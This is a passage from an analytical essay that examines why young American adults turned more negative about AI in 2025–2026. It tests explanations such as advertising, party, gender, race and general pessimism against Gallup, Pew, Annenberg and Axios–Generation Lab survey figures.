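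Gallup also asked which uses of AI are acceptable when a business clearly discloses them. Three-quarters of adults accepted AI for help with brainstorming or early drafts, and 53% accepted it for the final text, images or videos, but 62% rejected AI-made people or voices. Young adults were less accepting of every use, and 73% of them rejected AI-made people or voices. Disclosure alone can therefore achieve only so much, since people objected to these uses even when the question assumed it.

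Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley, thinks people want advertising to be "authentic and human-to-human". Young people may apply that standard to AI-made content in general. Stewart and Tanner quote young people who call such content "fake and deeply uncool", and a student who considers other people's use of AI a "red flag".

If disliking AI has become a matter of taste among young people, opinion could change quickly, because people would pick up the attitude from their friends without having a bad experience themselves. The attitude would also spread less easily to older people, who have different friends. This explanation fits the speed of the change and its concentration among the young better than most others do. But the evidence for it so far is mainly quotations, and to test it, pollsters would have to ask respondents what their friends think of AI.

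Dislike of AI advertising is especially strong among people under 30, but worry about AI's effect on the creative arts is also common among people aged 30 to 49. In Annenberg's first wave, 53% of young adults and 50% of people aged 30 to 49 expected AI to have a negative impact on the arts, compared with 38% and 32% in the two oldest groups.

People may object to AI in advertising because they dislike the look of AI images, sympathize with the actors and illustrators the images replace, or resent companies for cutting costs. The survey result can't distinguish among these reasons. Because Gallup had not asked the question before, the result also can't show whether young people's dislike grew between 2024 and 2026 or already existed in 2024.

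### Politics, gender and race

Young adults might also be more negative because they differ from older adults in ways other than age. For instance, if Democrats dislike AI more than Republicans do, and young people are more often Democrats, an age gap would appear even if age itself made no difference.

Party matters a good deal on some questions, such as advertising, where the difference was 23 points, but much less for overall opinion of AI. In Annenberg's summer wave, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 45% and 38% in the earlier wave.

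These figures allow an estimate of how much party could contribute to the age gap. If the share of Democrats were 20 points higher among young adults than among older ones, and the share of Republicans 20 points lower, party would account for 0.2 × 5, or 1 point, of the roughly 9-point age gap in the summer wave. On advertising, it would account for 0.2 × 23, or nearly 5 points, of the 21-point gap. The assumed 20-point differences are almost certainly too large.

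Another possible political explanation is that young people who oppose Donald Trump may have turned against a technology they associate with him. He returned to office in January 2025, between the two surveys in which the age gap opened, and Stewart and Tanner observe that his administration supports AI and has embedded it in government. But Democrats of all ages should then have turned against AI too, and the parties differ by only 5 to 7 points, so any such effect was probably small.

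Gender can explain even less of the age gap. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports that 43% of women and 36% of men expected AI to have a negative impact on society. Women were also less likely to expect a positive impact on themselves (17% versus 29%). But women make up roughly half of every age group, and their share is highest among the oldest because they live longer. This mix therefore makes older people look slightly more negative.

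Gender could still matter if young women had changed more than anyone else. In Just Capital's survey of 18-to-25-year-olds, 56% of young men said they were not concerned about AI cutting entry-level jobs in their field, compared with 45% of young women. Just Capital found that gender made more difference to optimism about entry-level work than what people had studied. The survey had no older respondents, so it can't show whether the gap between men and women is larger among the young. If young men answered just as older men do, young women would have to be about 20 points more negative than older women to produce a 10-point age gap.

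Racial differences between the age groups probably narrow the age gap a little. Young Americans are less likely than older ones to be White, and in the first Bentley-Gallup results White adults were more negative about AI than Asian or Black adults. In Pew's February 2026 survey, Asian adults were the only racial or ethnic group in which more people expected AI to affect them positively (41%) than negatively (20%).

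A proper analysis would use individual answers to compare young and older people of the same party, gender, race, education and income. Pew Research Center (2026) did something similar for race and found that differences between Asian adults and others persisted after it accounted for gender, age, income and education. It reports no such adjustment for its age comparisons, and neither do Gallup's articles on the 2026 survey.

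Even without that analysis, the age group's make-up is a poor explanation for most of the result. Young adults in 2023 were also more diverse than older adults and earned less, but they were less negative about AI. Their characteristics can't have changed enough in three years to move the age gap by 22 points.

### Pessimism about everything

Young people may be negative about AI because they are pessimistic in general. *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) reports an Axios-Generation Lab survey of 1,075 people aged 18 to 34, conducted from July 29 to August 4, 2026. In the survey, 66% disapproved of President Trump's performance and 48% rated the national economy as poor. Nearly all (96%) were concerned about the cost of rent, groceries, gas or utilities, and 78% said it would be difficult to find a job. Asked which party they trusted more to bring down the cost of living, 36% said neither, which was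 the most common answer.

Cyrus Beschloss, the chief executive of Generation Lab, described the respondents as "kind of thumbs-down on everything". He added that AI is a big disruptor and that "it's easy to point to one faceless thing as the cause". On this view, young people have real troubles, such as high rents and a slow job market, and blame AI for more of them than it has caused.

They weren't equally negative about everything. Only 47% had a positive or neutral view of capitalism, compared with 68% for socialism. The Conference Board's *Americans Continue to Support Free Enterprise over Socialism* (2026) reports growing support for socialism, particularly among younger people, although most Americans still prefer free enterprise. Young Americans seem to be rejecting how things are now more than answering every question negatively out of habit.

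Talev also reports that 71% were at least as comfortable with AI as a year earlier. This doesn't contradict the Bentley-Gallup result, because the 71% includes people who were uneasy in 2025 and are just as uneasy now. An 11-point rise in the harm share requires only about one young adult in nine to change their answer, and the other 29% could more than account for that.

The Axios-Generation Lab survey can't show whether general pessimism explains the age gap, because it had no respondents over 34 and Talev gives few comparisons with earlier years. Its stated margin of error, ±3.01 points, is almost exactly that of a simple random sample of 1,075 people, so the figure seems to leave out the effect of weighting.

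The Bentley-Gallup survey is a better test because the same people answered questions about AI, business and government. If general pessimism were responsible, opinion of all three should have worsened by similar amounts. The government effectiveness figures come from *Fewer say US federal government improves their lives, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026), and the 2026 business figures come from Gallup.

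| All adults | 2025 | 2026 | Worsened by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good | 31% | 39% | 8 points |
| The federal government is effective at improving people's lives | 51% | 43% | 8 points |
| Do not trust the federal government to act in society's interest | 69% | 74% | 5 points |
| Businesses have a positive impact on people's lives | 65% | 61% | 4 points |
| Trust businesses to act in society's interest | 43% | 41% | 2 points |

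Among all adults, opinion of AI worsened more than opinion of business but no more than opinion of government. By itself, the table fits the idea that opinion of AI worsened as part of a general rise in pessimism that year.

The fall in confidence in government seems to have had a different cause, though. Gallup's *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reports that trust in all three branches had reached record lows by the fall of 2026. But much of the change in views of government is partisan. According to Axios' *89% of Americans say government corruption is widespread* (2026), the share of Democrats who said corruption was widespread jumped from 76% to 91% in a year, and they drove most of the national rise. Brookings' *Historic polarization and historic lows in satisfaction with government* (2026) describes an especially sharp drop in satisfaction among Democrats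 during Trump's second term. If the same feeling had produced the negative views of AI, Democrats and Republicans should differ far more on AI than they do.

Changes in people's views of the economy don't match the change in opinion of AI very well either. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ economic optimism has declined* (2026) reports that the share of adults who expected the economy to be better in a year fell from 36% in April 2025 to 23% in July 2026. But the share who expected it to be worse also fell, from 45% to 36%, because many more people expected no change. Over roughly the same period, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose by 8 points.

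This explanation fits the previous year even less well. Between May 2024 and May 2025, the share of adults who thought the federal government was effective rose from 47% to 51%, and the share who had noticed products and services becoming less affordable fell from 80% to 69%. Yet the harm share among young adults rose 9 points. Americans' average confidence in major institutions, which Gallup measures separately, has been below 30% for five years in a row, while the AI harm share has both fallen and risen.

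These results are for all adults, and young people's mood may have changed differently. Confidence about finding a job, for example, collapsed mainly among the young. Pessimism about their own economic prospects therefore fits the timing of the age gap much better than general pessimism does. CBS News found in May 2026 that people under 50 were especially likely to feel they had worse opportunities than their parents' generation, but that group is too broad to distinguish young adults from people in their forties.

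The most useful comparison would be between young adults' views of AI and their views of business and government in the same two surveys, but Gallup's published summaries for 2026 give views of business and government only for all adults. The overall 4-point fall in positive views of business could include no change among young adults, or a fall of as much as 20 points if nobody over 30 changed their mind. A fall of 2 or 3 points among young adults would mean that they had turned against AI in particular, while a fall of 11 would make AI look like one part of a wider loss of faith in companies.
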